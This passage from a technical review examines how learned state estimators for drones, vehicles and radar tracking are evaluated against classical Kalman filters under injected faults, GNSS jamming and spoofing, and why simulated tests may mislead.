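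Passing a 95 per cent coverage test shows that a learned covariance gives valid bounds at about two standard deviations, but a protection level with a risk of one in ten million depends on errors beyond five. Conformal prediction avoids the Gaussian assumption but needs enough calibration runs to include these rare errors. It needs 19 runs to give a finite bound at a risk of 5 per cent, and about ten million at a risk of one in ten million.

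An estimator could meet any integrity requirement by always reporting a very large covariance, so engineers also measure availability, the share of time the protection level stays below the alert limit. A useful test of a learned estimator would record the true error, the protection level and any warning at every step of each fault scenario. It would fail any run in which the error exceeded the alert limit without a timely warning, and count the time after a warning as lost service.

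## Training overlap, baseline tuning and discarded runs

Choices made before any fault is injected can decide a comparison between a learned and a classical estimator. The learned filter may have trained on the same kind of fault, the classical one may start with badly wrong noise settings, or the average may leave out failed runs. Two papers from 2026 give enough detail to work out how much such choices matter.

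### A learned Sage-Husa filter on unfamiliar dynamics

Majewski and Żugaj first trained their learned Sage-Husa filter, in which a network sets the speed of adaptation, on simulated runs of the Lorenz system. They then tested it, without retraining, on a different chaotic path, the Rössler system. The measurement noise was a Gaussian mixture with occasional wide errors in both cases. On Lorenz, 5 per cent of the measurements had five times the ordinary variance. On Rössler, 10 per cent had ten times the ordinary variance. The sensor also changed, from one that reports two coordinates to one that reports a distance and a bearing. The table gives the average errors of six of the eight filters over 10,000 runs on each system:

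| Filter | Lorenz (training system) | Rössler (unfamiliar) | Rössler runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.652 | 2.894 | 2.25% |
| Sage-Husa filter, longer memory | 0.684 | 2.255 | 2.29% |
| Variational Bayesian filter | 0.641 | 1.172 | 5.37% |
| Learnable extended Kalman filter | 0.434 | 2.838 | 2.31% |
| KalmanNet | 0.694 | 29.792 | 2.23% |
| New filter | 0.527 | 0.493 | 2.23% |

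The learnable extended Kalman filter, which uses a network to rescale the classical gain, was more accurate than the new filter on the Lorenz system but hardly better than the ordinary extended Kalman filter on the Rössler system. The new filter did about equally well on both. These results are good evidence for a design that keeps the Kalman equations and uses the network only to control how fast the filter adapts.

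KalmanNet's figure is less informative than it looks, because KalmanNet learned its gain for a sensor whose second output is a coordinate, and on Rössler the second output is an angle. The new filter recalculates the measurement matrix $H$ for the new sensor at every step, but KalmanNet's learned gain has no such adjustment. *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) states that KalmanNet's design assumes a fixed model of the motion and the sensor, so the test confirms a known limitation. Retraining KalmanNet on Rössler would show how much of the error is due to the change of system.

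This test used new motion and a new sensor but the same family of noise. Neither system had a lasting bias, a drift or a frozen reading, so the result is much stronger evidence about unfamiliar dynamics than about unfamiliar faults.

### Failed runs and unlucky training

The averages leave out every run in which the error exceeded 100 or the calculation broke down. On Rössler, 2.17 per cent of the runs failed because the simulated path was unstable, and it is fair to exclude those. The other excluded runs are failures of the filters. They make up only 0.06 per cent of all runs for the new filter, so leaving them out hardly matters, but 3.2 per cent for the variational Bayesian filter. If each of those runs counted as an average error of 100, the variational Bayesian filter's mean would rise from 1.17 to about 4.4, and it would fall from second to seventh of the eight filters.

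By contrast, the failure criterion can hardly detect KalmanNet's failures, because Majewski and Żugaj clipped its estimates to between −50 and 50 to keep the calculation stable. The Rössler path normally stays within about 25 of zero on each axis, so an error averaged over the three axes can't reach 100. The table therefore shows the same failure rate for KalmanNet and the new filter, although KalmanNet's average error was 60 times as large. The clipping also limits that average error, so its value of 29.792 partly reflects the chosen limit.

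The new filter's error of 0.493 came from a single trained network. Majewski and Żugaj also trained 100 others, each from different random starting weights. On Rössler, the median error of these networks was 0.527, so the published network was fairly typical. Their mean error was 0.872, with a standard deviation of 1.299, which is roughly what would result if 93 networks had an error of 0.53 and the other seven had an error of 5.5, almost twice that of the extended Kalman filter. On Lorenz, the system used for training, the networks' mean error was 0.661, slightly worse than the extended Kalman filter's 0.652, but their median was clearly better at 0.528.

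Failed runs also matter more once the unlucky seeds are included. Over all 100 networks, 3.57 per cent of the Rössler runs failed, about 1.4 percentage points more than the unstable paths explain. Counting those extra failures as errors of 100 would raise the mean error from 0.87 to about 2.3, close to the 2.4 that the better of the two classical Sage-Husa filters would score on the same basis. The typical trained network is still much better than that filter.

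A developer can deal with this by training several networks and choosing one that does well on validation data, which is legitimate if the test data play no part in the choice. Majewski and Żugaj do not fully keep the test data out of their design choices, because they justify their three-layer design partly by its Rössler results. The effect is probably small, since the median errors for one, three and five layers lie between 0.521 and 0.555. The choice between median and mean error mattered more for another design decision, because leaving out one of the network's inputs lowered the median to 0.476 but raised the mean to 1.060.

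They give no comparable spread for the learned baselines, so one unlucky training run could explain some of a baseline's error, though it is unlikely to explain all of KalmanNet's.

### The drone test before the outage

For the drone test, Majewski and Żugaj used recordings of a small quadrotor flying indoors, where a camera system measured its true path to within a millimetre. They trained the network on about six and a half minutes of flight and tested it on three other recordings, each a 10 s circle. Artificial noise on the camera measurements stood in for an ordinary positioning system. In one condition they doubled the variance of this noise for 2 s, and in another they removed the external measurements for 2 s. The table gives the root-mean-square position errors:

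| Condition | Extended Kalman filter | Best classical adaptive filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 0.537 m | 0.529 m | 0.091 m |
| Noise variance doubled for 2 s | 0.678 m | 0.635 m | 0.127 m |
| Outage of 2 s | 3.235 m | 2.393 m | 0.463 m |

In the outage, the extended Kalman filter's error was seven times that of the learned filter, and the best adaptive filter's was five times. Most of this gap existed before the outage. Without any added fault, the adaptive filter's error was 5.8 times that of the learned filter, so the outage reduced this ratio. When the noise variance doubled, the learned filter's error rose by 40 per cent and the adaptive filter's by 20 per cent, although the learned filter remained far more accurate.

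The noise settings probably explain much of the initial gap. The position noise came from the same model as the training noise. At full strength, 95 per cent of the errors have a standard deviation of 1 m and the other 5 per cent have one of 5 m, which gives an overall variance of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2 m². All the filters started with a measurement variance of 0.05 m², which is 44 times too small. The strength varied during training, down to a minimum that Majewski and Żugaj do not state. The disturbance they injected only doubled the variance, a small change compared with the initial mismatch. The network had learned to correct this mismatch during training, but the extended Kalman filter has no way to do so.

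The classical adaptive filters should have been able to correct it too. The best one had a memory of about one second, so ten seconds gave it time to adapt. But Majewski and Żugaj do not say how many times its nominal value a variance could reach under their limits. If the maximum was below 44 times, none of the filters could reach the right measurement variance. Ko and Shafieezadeh publish their limits, which run from 0.1 to 50 times the nominal value and would just have allowed the correction.

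The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the learned filter had the same safeguards. If a classical Sage-Husa filter raises both $Q$ and $R$, the gain barely changes. The learned filter can change the balance between them by adapting each variance at a different speed. This is an advantage over a classical filter with a single adaptation speed, but it may not be one over a fixed filter with a better balance.

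A rough calculation in one dimension suggests how much a fixed filter might gain. In the steady state, random measurement noise of variance $R^*$ adds $\frac{K}{2-K}R^*$ to the variance of the estimate. Assume that the filter receives a position 1,000 times a second, with noise at full strength, and adds its process variance $Q$ at every step:

| Filter settings | Gain | Error caused by the noise |
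|---|---|---|
| $R=0.05$, $Q=0.01$ (nominal values in the test) | 0.36 | 0.69 m |
| $R=2.2$, $Q=0.01$ | 0.065 | 0.27 m |
| $R=2.2$, $Q=0.0001$ | 0.0067 | 0.09 m |

The first result is not far from the extended Kalman filter's 0.54 m, and the last matches the learned filter's 0.09 m. Even the smallest gain removes most of an error within 0.3 s. The real filter has 19 state components instead of one, so this doesn't prove that tuning would close the gap, but it makes a tuned baseline the obvious missing experiment. It would also be useful to run an ordinary extended Kalman filter with $Q$ and $R$ fixed at the learned filter's average values. If the error stayed near 0.09 m, the learned filter's advantage would come mainly from better settings, and its continuous adaptation would matter little.

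The errors at the start of the outage may also explain most of the drift during it. With no added fault, the extended Kalman filter's attitude error was 0.147 radians (8.4 degrees), and the learned filter's was 2.0 degrees. If these errors were all tilt and stayed constant, $\tfrac12 g\theta T^2$ gives a position error after 2 s of 2.9 m for the extended Kalman filter and 0.7 m for the learned filter. The reported outage errors were 3.2 m and 0.46 m. As in Levenhar and Klein's test, the outage errors largely reflected how accurate each filter was when the outage began.

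The outage test provides strong evidence for the learned filter. During the outage, the program switched every filter to another motion model, which predicts the drone's movement from its motor commands and treats the IMU readings as measurements. The network had not been trained with this model, yet its filter stayed stable and drifted least. Because the program controlled the switch, the test didn't show whether the filters could detect an outage. Majewski and Żugaj also transferred the network trained on drone flights to the two chaotic systems, which showed that what it had learned was not tied to one vehicle. The errors were 0.55 to 0.59 on Lorenz and 0.52 to 0.86 on Rössler, depending on how they connected the network's inputs.

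Majewski and Żugaj left KalmanNet and the other learned filters out of their drone test. They argue that these filters have no safeguards to keep their estimates bounded, would probably fail on a 19-component state and would need a substantial redesign. The redesign is a fair reason to exclude them, but the danger of divergence is a weaker one because the test ran on recordings, where a wrong estimate can't cause a crash. Majewski and Żugaj also left out the variational Bayesian filter because it diverged in preliminary trials. Reporting that failure in the results table would have been more useful than omitting the filter.

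### How much tuning can change a ranking

In *Optimization or Architecture*, Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023) developed a neural filter for tracking targets with a Doppler radar, and it beat a standard Kalman filter. They then noticed that they had trained the neural filter to minimise its position error but had set the Kalman filter's $Q$ and $R$ by measuring the noise. When they trained $Q$ and $R$ on the same data to minimise the same error, the Kalman filter became more accurate than the neural one. They list ten earlier studies without this control, including one on KalmanNet. They argue that comparisons without it can't show what the network adds, but not that neural filters are useless.

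Correct noise values are not always the best settings. Suppose the example filter's IMU overstates each second's motion by 2 m. The random noise is unchanged, so an engineer who measures it would keep the gain at 0.4. The estimate is then 3 m too far forward on average, and the root-mean-square error is 3.3 m. Raising $Q$ to 9 m² increases the gain to 0.75 and reduces the root-mean-square error to 1.7 m. The new $Q$ overstates the random noise, but it makes the filter rely less on a faulty prediction.

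Majewski, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Unscented Kalman Filtering via Recurrent Meta-Adaptation of Sigma-Point Weights*, include a tuned baseline in their test of another learned filter. An unscented Kalman filter carries a small set of sample points through the motion equations, and their network adjusts the weights of those points. They simulated radar tracking with large false readings in a tenth of the measurements. In the test on unfamiliar manoeuvres, the false readings also had twice the training variance. These are the average position errors over 1,000 runs of each kind:

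| Filter | Training conditions | Unfamiliar manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Unscented Kalman filter, standard settings | 105.0 m | 196.0 m |
| Unscented Kalman filter, tuned | 17.8 m | 49.7 m |
| Learned filter | 6.3 m | 44.6 m |

On the unfamiliar manoeuvres, the learned filter's error was 77 per cent below that of the standard filter but only 10 per cent below that of the tuned one. In the training conditions, its error was 65 per cent below the tuned filter's, so the network learned something useful that tuning did not provide, but much of that benefit did not carry over to the new manoeuvres. The tuned filter may also have had room to improve, because the reported tuning covered only the spread and weighting of the sample points. The nominal $R$ did not account for the false readings, which raised the average noise variance in the harder test to 4.9 times that value.

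A classical filter's win over a learned estimator is stronger evidence if the classical filter was not tuned. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation*, trained KalmanNet on about 5,000 recorded radar tracks of vehicles. On two separate drives, its errors were generally larger and more erratic than those of an untuned classical filter that mixes several motion models. Two drives are a small sample, but tuning the classical filter could only have strengthened the result. The follow-up study, *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, reports that an improved version narrows the gap with classical filters on real traffic data.

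### A Bayesian network and a familiar flight area

In *Neural Aided Kalman Filtering for UAV State Estimation in Degraded Sensing Environments*, Gupta and Guven (2026) track drones with a simulated ground-based radar. Their Bayesian Neural Kalman Filter uses a network whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. The network predicts the drone's position from two successive radar measurements. The filter runs the network 100 times with randomly drawn weights, takes the mean and spread of the predictions, and then applies an ordinary Kalman correction.

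They used more than 5,000 simulated flights and three levels of radar noise. At the low level, the measured distance has a standard deviation of 1 m and the angles 0.001 degrees. Both are ten times as large at the medium level and 100 times as large at the high level. Gupta and Guven also made copies of every flight with a quarter or half of the measurements removed. The average position errors were:

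| Radar noise | Extended Kalman filter | Unscented Kalman filter | Network alone | Network with Kalman correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.33 m | 0.33 m | 5.83 m | 1.05 m |
| Medium | 5.49 m | 5.80 m | 7.31 m | 4.92 m |
| High | 35.16 m | 66.78 m | 13.13 m | 8.63 m |

Gupta and Guven report that the classical filters were three times as accurate as the new filter at low noise, and that the new filter was at least four times as accurate as the classical ones at high noise. But their statement that the new filter is better on average depends almost entirely on the high-noise runs.

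The network's error of 13 m at high noise is surprisingly small. Averaging two distance measurements with 100 m of noise each still leaves an uncertainty of 71 m, and the angles give only the direction, so the network can't have reached 13 m from these measurements alone. It must have learned where the simulated flights usually take place relative to the radar, which stayed in the same position throughout. This helps if real drones fly in the same area, but it could pull the estimate towards the wrong place if they fly 200 m further away. Gupta and Guven list the fixed radar as a limitation, and moving it between training and test would show how much the result depends on the radar's position.

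Training and test also used the same three noise levels, and the network received the standard deviations as inputs. Gupta and Guven gave the classical filters equivalent information, so this didn't disadvantage them. But the test can't show how the learned filter would respond if the radar became noisier without warning. Gupta and Guven acknowledge that all the noise was Gaussian, so the test had no spikes, biases or drifts.

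The thinned copies may have created another overlap. Gupta and Guven split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, but they do not say whether all copies of a flight stayed in the same part. If they assigned the copies at random, about 96 per cent of the test copies had another copy of the same flight in the training data. The effect may be small, because a modest network that receives only two measurements at a time can't easily memorise whole flights. Keeping all copies of a flight together would remove the doubt with no downside.

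The classical baselines also look weaker than they should be. Gupta and Guven suggest that these filters did badly because they could not adapt their process noise, $Q$, as the radar noise rose. But a filter that knows the radar noise, $R$, lowers its gain without any change to $Q$. If the example filter's GNSS noise rose from 2 to 200 m and the filter knew it, the gain would fall from 0.4 to 0.005 and the error would eventually settle at 14 m, about 11 times its original value. In the radar test, the noise also rose 100-fold, but the extended Kalman filter's error rose 107-fold.

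A badly chosen $Q$ is one possible reason, and the paper does not report how $Q$ was chosen. The flights, which last about 14 s on average, may also be too short for a classical filter to recover from a poor starting estimate. The network doesn't have this problem because it has already learned the flight area. A fairer comparison would tune $Q$ and start the classical filters with the average position and spread of the training flights.

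### Controls for a fair comparison

To test whether a filter can handle unfamiliar faults, researchers need to keep whole families of faults out of the training data. They could train it on spikes and raised noise, for example, and test it on drifts, frozen readings and delays. Majewski and colleagues tested with larger spikes from the same distribution, which are a stronger version of a familiar fault. Mortada and colleagues used a better design on a small scale, testing three networks on a sudden jump in the noise that only one of them had seen in training. The difference between results on familiar and unfamiliar faults shows how much a filter depends on having seen the fault. A filter can also fail on a familiar fault. In Ko and Shafieezadeh's radar test, KalmanNet followed false reflections almost completely, even though it had trained on the same kind.

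The classical filters should get the same training data as the network, including the injected faults. The tester can then tune $Q$, $R$ and any gate or adaptation speed to optimize the same score, and fix them before the test. A filter given the true noise at every moment is a useful reference. If an ordinary tuned filter comes close to it, the network has little room to do better.

The results should include every run except those in which the simulated system itself breaks down. A mean needs an arbitrary penalty for failed runs, but a median or a 95th percentile does not, because failed runs can be ranked as the worst. The 95th percentile stays finite as long as fewer than 5 per cent of the runs fail. The failure criterion also has to be able to detect failure in every filter, so the tester shouldn't clip only one filter's estimates below the failure limit.

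Every learned method in the comparison needs to be trained with several seeds. If 7 per cent of trained networks are bad, as the figures for the learned Sage-Husa filter suggest, there is a 70 per cent chance that five seeds will produce no bad network. With 40 seeds, the chance is about 5 per cent. Training that many can take a lot of compute for large networks, but most of the networks discussed here are small.

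Most of these repairs to the drone test would need no new flights. Majewski and Żugaj could rerun the same recordings with a tuned extended Kalman filter, publish the limits on the variances, and add a slow drift or a frozen position that the network was not trained on.

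## From simulation to recorded data, hardware and flight

Most of the tests described so far ran in simulation or on altered recordings. Engineers call the difference between such a test and the real situation the reality gap. As *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out, one experiment can combine simulated and real parts. The table lists the usual combinations, roughly in order of realism:

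| Kind of test | What is real | What the tester assumes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical simulation | the estimator's code | motion, noise and faults | anything missing from the equations |
| Physics simulator with the real flight software | the autopilot's code as well | sensors, vehicle and weather | hardware delays, vibration, receiver firmware |
| Log replay with injected faults | motion and ordinary sensor noise | the fault and its effect on other sensors | how a wrong estimate changes the motion |
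| Hardware in the loop | a receiver or flight computer | the signals that reach it | effects of the antenna, mounting and surroundings |
| Real vehicle with emulated sensors | flight, IMU and onboard computing | the output of the emulated sensor | how the replaced sensor would itself fail |
| Flight or driving under real interference | the whole system and the interference | that the trial resembles later use | rare faults, exact repeats |

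Each row makes the test more realistic in one way but may make it less realistic in another. In a physics simulator, the vehicle steers using the estimate, but the sensor noise is artificial. A replayed log has real noise, but the estimate can't change the vehicle's path. A learned estimator may fail only when unfamiliar noise combines with steering errors caused by its own estimates, and the first four kinds of test can miss that failure.

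### Real flight software in a simulated world

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) justifies trusting simulators with the common argument that simulated and real drones share much of their source code. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) provide a direct check of this in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. They ran 11,160 simulated flights of a search-and-rescue drone and found seven kinds of failure in how it switched between flight modes. They then reproduced six of them on a real hexacopter with the same version of PX4.

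Four of the six simulated failures recurred on the real drone, and in one of them the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. The other two involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross. After crossing it, the simulated drone ignored the pilot's command to take control, but the real drone obeyed. Shared code was therefore not enough to make the simulator reliable. With only six cases, the true share of simulated failures that recur could be anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent. Repeating simulated failures also can't reveal failures that the simulator misses.

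In the seventh failure, the most relevant to state estimation, noise in the simulated GPS made the drone alternate between landing and taking off. Chambers and colleagues did not try to reproduce it outdoors, because they could not easily control conditions such as satellite positions.

Simulators can still expose failures that log replay would hide. In *Towards Offline Navigation for Small UAVs Using Lightweight CNNs and Satellite Maps*, Kempf, Umansky and Kochersberger (2026) simulated a drone in the Gazebo simulator. Three neural networks estimated the drone's position by comparing camera images with a satellite map, and the PX4 autopilot's Kalman filter used the result. The researchers then froze this estimate for 10 s. PX4 lands the drone automatically when it detects that the position is missing, but the frozen position looked valid, so the drone kept flying.

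The drone usually recovered on a straight path in still air, but it generally became unstable in gusts. The outcome therefore depended on the wind model, which Kempf and colleagues had to tune by hand because the simulator's aerodynamics were limited. The test identifies a real danger but can't establish how much wind the drone would tolerate.

### VAIPOSA and its injected faults

Gomez, Griggio and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of faults in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT* (positioning, navigation and timing). Their system, VAIPOSA, gets position from a satellite positioning program and from a second program that tracks the car's motion in camera images with the help of neural networks. A supervisor blocks any source that fails a fixed check and weights each remaining source by its recent quality. An extended Kalman filter then combines them.

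They used CARLA, an urban driving simulator, but replaced its built-in GNSS sensor, which only adds noise to the true position. Their version traces a line from the car to every satellite and weakens the signal if a building or tree is in the way. Each of the 360 scenarios included one injected fault. Either the program blocked all but a few randomly chosen satellites, or one or both cameras delivered black or frozen images. The table summarises the root-mean-square position errors of the individual runs:

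| Configuration | Median run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |
| Both sources, fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
| Satellites only | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
| Cameras only | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |

In the median run, fixed weights did nearly as well as the supervisor, so most of the improvement came from having two sources. The supervisor mainly helped by preventing very large errors, as a safety mechanism should.

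The faults were rather easy for the supervisor, though, because it has specific checks for frozen images and dead cameras. The test mostly shows that these checks work on the faults they were written for. A dirty lens or a slowly failing camera would be harder. The satellite fault was also unusually simple, because it left the remaining signals intact, whereas jamming weakens all the signals in its band. Gomez and colleagues tuned the supervisor's settings on some of the test scenarios, which may have inflated the results. They acknowledge that they tested few faults and that the system still needs testing on real hardware.

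### Clean images, steady sensors and punctual data

An older study shows how badly a simulator can mislead when the images are too clean. Bednář, Petrlík and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Reliable Visual Inertial Odometry Approaches for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, compared three classical programs that estimate motion from camera images and IMU data. The table gives their median position errors with a downward-facing camera at 1 m/s:

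| Program | Steering a simulated drone | Recorded real flights |
|---|---|---|
| VINS-Fusion | 0.04 m | 5.32 m (one successful run of three) |
| S-MSCKF | 0.06 m | 0.48 m |
| SVO | 0.35 m | 6.10 m |

Relying on simulation alone would have led to the wrong choice of program for the real drone. VINS-Fusion was the most accurate in simulation but too unstable to steer the drone safely, whereas S-MSCKF steered it successfully.

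The simulated images had no direct sunlight, motion blur, automatic exposure or lens distortion. The real IMU data also contained propeller vibration, and VINS-Fusion and S-MSCKF diverged until the team raised the estimators' accelerometer noise settings. A defect in the camera's exposure control caused another failure by making the images flicker. S-MSCKF failed on every recording made with the camera tilted down by 30 degrees. A tester would be unlikely to think of simulating this defect before seeing it.

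Vibration is missing from many simulated IMUs. Bensch, Mittmann and colleagues (2023), in *Secure PNT with Sensor Fusion and Machine Learning*, compared simulated and recorded IMU data for a car and attributed most of the difference in noise to vibration. The drone simulation in *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) also did not fully reproduce the effects of temperature and electromagnetic interference, and its gyroscope drift was switched off, which matters most in a long outage.

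Simulators can also hide delays caused by slow processing. In VAIPOSA's tests, CARLA ran in a synchronous mode, in which the simulated world waits for the positioning programs at every step, so measurements could not go out of date during processing as they can on a real vehicle. Such delays are a practical problem for learned systems. On a small onboard computer, the networks of Kempf and colleagues averaged 5.7 position estimates a second, and sometimes produced only three, against a target of ten.

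### A filter trained only in simulation

Researchers can also train an estimator in simulation and test it on real recordings. Versano and Klein (2026), in *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation*, did this with two networks that set a classical filter's noise covariances, one for the IMU and one for the GNSS positions. The training data came from five simple simulated paths, such as a circle and a sine wave, with 25 levels of white Gaussian noise. The test data were 160 minutes of recordings from three vehicles. The average position errors were:

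| Vehicle | Fixed noise settings | Classical adaptive filter | Learned noise settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in Hong Kong | 3.79 m | 3.48 m | 3.07 m |
| Off-road vehicle | 4.69 m | 3.55 m | 2.94 m |
| Small robot | 2.90 m | 2.82 m | 2.56 m |

On average, the learned filter's error was 12.7 per cent below the adaptive filter's, and it was lower on 13 of the 15 recordings. The adaptive filter is a fair baseline because it also adjusts its noise settings as it runs. The gain was consistent across three vehicles and three IMUs, which is decent evidence that a network can learn to estimate ordinary noise from simulated examples.

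It is less clear how real the position noise was. The reference path in all three datasets comes from RTK (real-time kinematic positioning), a form of GNSS that is accurate to centimetres, but Versano and Klein do not explain where the filter's less accurate fixes came from. They may have added noise to the reference, in which case only the IMU data were fully real. That would explain how their position network could take in 100 fixes a second, far more than ordinary receivers deliver. It would also fit the size of the errors. With 1.5 m of noise on each axis, the lowest level in training, a raw fix has a three-dimensional error of 2.6 m, about the same as the learned filter's error on the robot.

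The test included no injected outages, spikes or other faults, so it doesn't show that the networks tolerate faults. The training data would also prepare them poorly for an outage, because the simulated IMU had no constant bias. If the accelerometer noise is in m/s², even the highest simulated level would cause only about 0.2 m of drift in 30 s, compared with 22.5 m for the bias in the outage example. Versano and Klein warn that the networks may do worse when real conditions differ greatly from the simulation.

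Versano and Klein may also have tuned their filter partly on the test data. The filter blends the networks' covariances with fixed ones, in proportions they chose by trying many combinations, but they do not say which data they used to choose them. If they used the test recordings, the complete filter was tuned on those recordings, even though its networks were trained only in simulation.

### Real receivers under jamming

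Simulated jamming usually removes the fixes or adds random noise to them, but Mendes and Margreiter found that a real receiver can also keep delivering fixes that are metres off. To examine such errors more closely, Kesić, Blatnik and colleagues (2025), in *JaGNet*, fed generated satellite signals by cable into a cheap commercial receiver, together with one of three jamming signals at six power levels. The average error was 1.7 m at fixed locations and about 8 m on two simulated bus routes.

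An error of 1.7 m is smaller than the ordinary GNSS noise in the example filter, so a gate can't detect it. It also doesn't average out like noise. Subtracting a single constant offset, which Kesić and colleagues estimated from other locations, removed 61 per cent of the error at the fixed locations. A simulator that represents jamming only as extra white noise would therefore understate the harm jamming does.

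The receiver's own warnings were unreliable too. Its monitor flagged every 10 s window with narrow-band jamming but at most 7 per cent of those with wide-band jamming. A simulation that raises a fault flag whenever jamming starts makes the estimator's task too easy.

Five repetitions with the same jammer at the same location also gave different average errors, ranging from 1.4 to 2.2 m. Kesić and colleagues attribute such variation to the receiver's firmware, whose response depends partly on what it is processing when the jamming starts. A hardware test therefore needs repeated runs, and a simulated receiver needs some randomness in its response. The cable connection excluded reflections, obstructions and antenna effects, so these tests can't show how jamming combines with them. Shielding a real antenna, as in the Hengqin outage test, makes the receiver lose and recover the signal but doesn't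 reproduce jamming.

To simulate spoofing, testers can add false signals to a recording of the raw radio signal. Bensch and colleagues did this with recordings made on a car near Munich, and played the result to a software receiver and a commercial one. The genuine signals kept their natural noise and reflections. But the false signals lacked some of the atmospheric errors of genuine ones, so when an attack on the receiver's clock began, the noise changed visibly and the reported position became more accurate.

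A neural network could learn to recognise these unnaturally clean signals instead of spoofing in general. Bensch and colleagues trained a detector that identified all the spoofed signals, but the attacks came from their own simulator. A test with recorded attacks would show whether the detector had learned anything more general.

### A real drone with emulated satellite fixes

*MIXED-SENSE* (Pant, Lin and colleagues, 2024) simulated only a drone's satellite receiver and kept the rest of the drone real. The drone flew in an indoor hall, where 60 cameras tracked it. The Gazebo simulator moved a copy of the drone through an outdoor scene, calculated the GNSS positions it would receive there, and sent them to the real drone by Wi-Fi. The autopilot combined these positions with data from the drone's own IMU, so the vibration and motor response were real.

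The emulated fixes arrived after about 27 ms, but PX4 was set for the 100 ms delay of a typical receiver. Pant and colleagues therefore delayed each fix by another 73 ms. Otherwise, the filter would have compared each fix with the drone's position 73 ms before the fix was measured, an error of 0.73 m at 10 m/s. The method works only if the emulation is faster than the real sensor, and a constant extra delay does not reproduce a real receiver's irregular delays.

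They then emulated meaconing, an attack that rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals from another place. The false positions pulled the drone off course while its innovations stayed below the alarm threshold, and it crashed without triggering a failsafe. In another run, a network of cameras supplied independent positions, which the drone used to correct its path after a detector flagged the attack.

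The crash confirms on a real vehicle what the closed-loop simulations suggested about undetected drift. However, the autopilot received the false positions as already computed values, so the experiment can't show whether a spoofer could make a real receiver produce them. A single demonstration also can't establish a failure rate.

### Recordings of live interference

Trials with live interference avoid that problem, and several teams have recorded data at Norway's Jammertest event. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes a 2024 dataset covering jamming and spoofing. The team's car carried GNSS receivers, a phone, a dashboard camera and an IMU, whose data make the dataset especially useful for testing state estimators. *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) adds labelled recordings of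 meaconing and several kinds of jamming from two test areas. Another public dataset, from *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), contains spoofed and ordinary signals from several smartphone models.

Recordings can also capture unplanned interference. Kesić and colleagues used data from an icebreaker's voyage to Antarctica, with 153 interference events in 180 days.

Live attacks are less orderly than simulated ones. At the 2024 event, according to *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025), strong jamming reached as far as 73 km. The organisers began spoofing only after the jamming had succeeded, and not every position was false because of obstructions and interruptions. A simulated attack that switches from entirely genuine to entirely false positions doesn't reproduce this mixture of the two.

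The labels also need checking. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) labels a position as attacked only when it is more than 10 m from the truth, so about the first seven seconds of the slow drift against the example filter would be labelled clean. Dataset names can mislead too. *GNSS/GPS Spoofing and Jamming Identification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2025) uses a drone-spoofing dataset in which the genuine signals came from a road vehicle and the attacks were simulated.

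Replaying a live recording has the same limitation as any log replay. These recordings also capture interference rather than sensor failures, so they can't validate a model of a faulty accelerometer or wheel sensor.

### Checking a fault model against recorded faults

A simulated fault can look plausible and still have the wrong size, duration or frequency. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a simulator with 20 classes of fault. It supports the simulator's realism by arguing that the effects of five representative faults make physical sense and resemble patterns in earlier publications. This check can catch a sensor reading that moves in the wrong direction, but it can't show that the simulated faults match real ones closely enough for a pass or fail decision.

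Testing against independent recordings gives much stronger evidence. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) set its detection thresholds with data from Stanford and then tested them on live interference in Norway. It used the same receiver and antenna in both places, so the result is only weak evidence of how the thresholds would perform on other equipment.

Kesić and colleagues show that a detector's laboratory performance may not carry over to field recordings. In the laboratory, all five of their networks detected at least 99.4 per cent of the jammed windows, with at most 3.3 per cent false alarms. On recordings from Jammertest, one of them raised an alarm in 60.6 per cent of the windows without jamming, while JaGNet raised none. Only 64 windows were clean, but the difference is too large to be chance. Healthy signals were stronger and more varied outdoors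 than in the laboratory, so simulated healthy data needs validating as much as simulated faults do.

For a GNSS fault model, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect recorded faults with an independent reference path, and subtract that path from the reported positions to obtain the errors.
2. Fit the model to some of the recordings, and set aside others from different days, places and receivers.
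3. Compare simulated faults with the recordings set aside. The comparison should cover the size, duration and correlation of the errors, how they begin and end, and the receiver's status flags.
4. Run the same estimators on both sets, and compare their errors, rejected fixes and recovery times.

The last step matters most, because a fault model may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Suppose recorded jamming causes an error of 8 m in a classical filter and 6 m in a learned one, while simulated jamming causes errors of 4 m and 3 m. The simulation ranks the two filters correctly, but both would pass a 5 m limit in simulation and fail it with the recorded jamming.

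Rare faults remain hard to validate. If 30 recorded jamming episodes contain no frozen fix, frozen fixes could still occur in nearly 10 per cent of episodes. The tester should therefore keep a separate test for frozen fixes, even if a model that fits the recordings never produces one.

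## What passing the tests allows one to claim

A learned estimator might survive 10,000 simulated outages, resist a gradient attack and come through a stress-testing search without a crash. These results don't add up to a general claim of robustness, because each kind of evidence supports a different statement:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | an upper limit on the failure rate, for runs drawn in the same way | the failure rate when runs are drawn differently |
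| A failure found by a search | at least one failure exists in the tested setting | how often it would occur in use |
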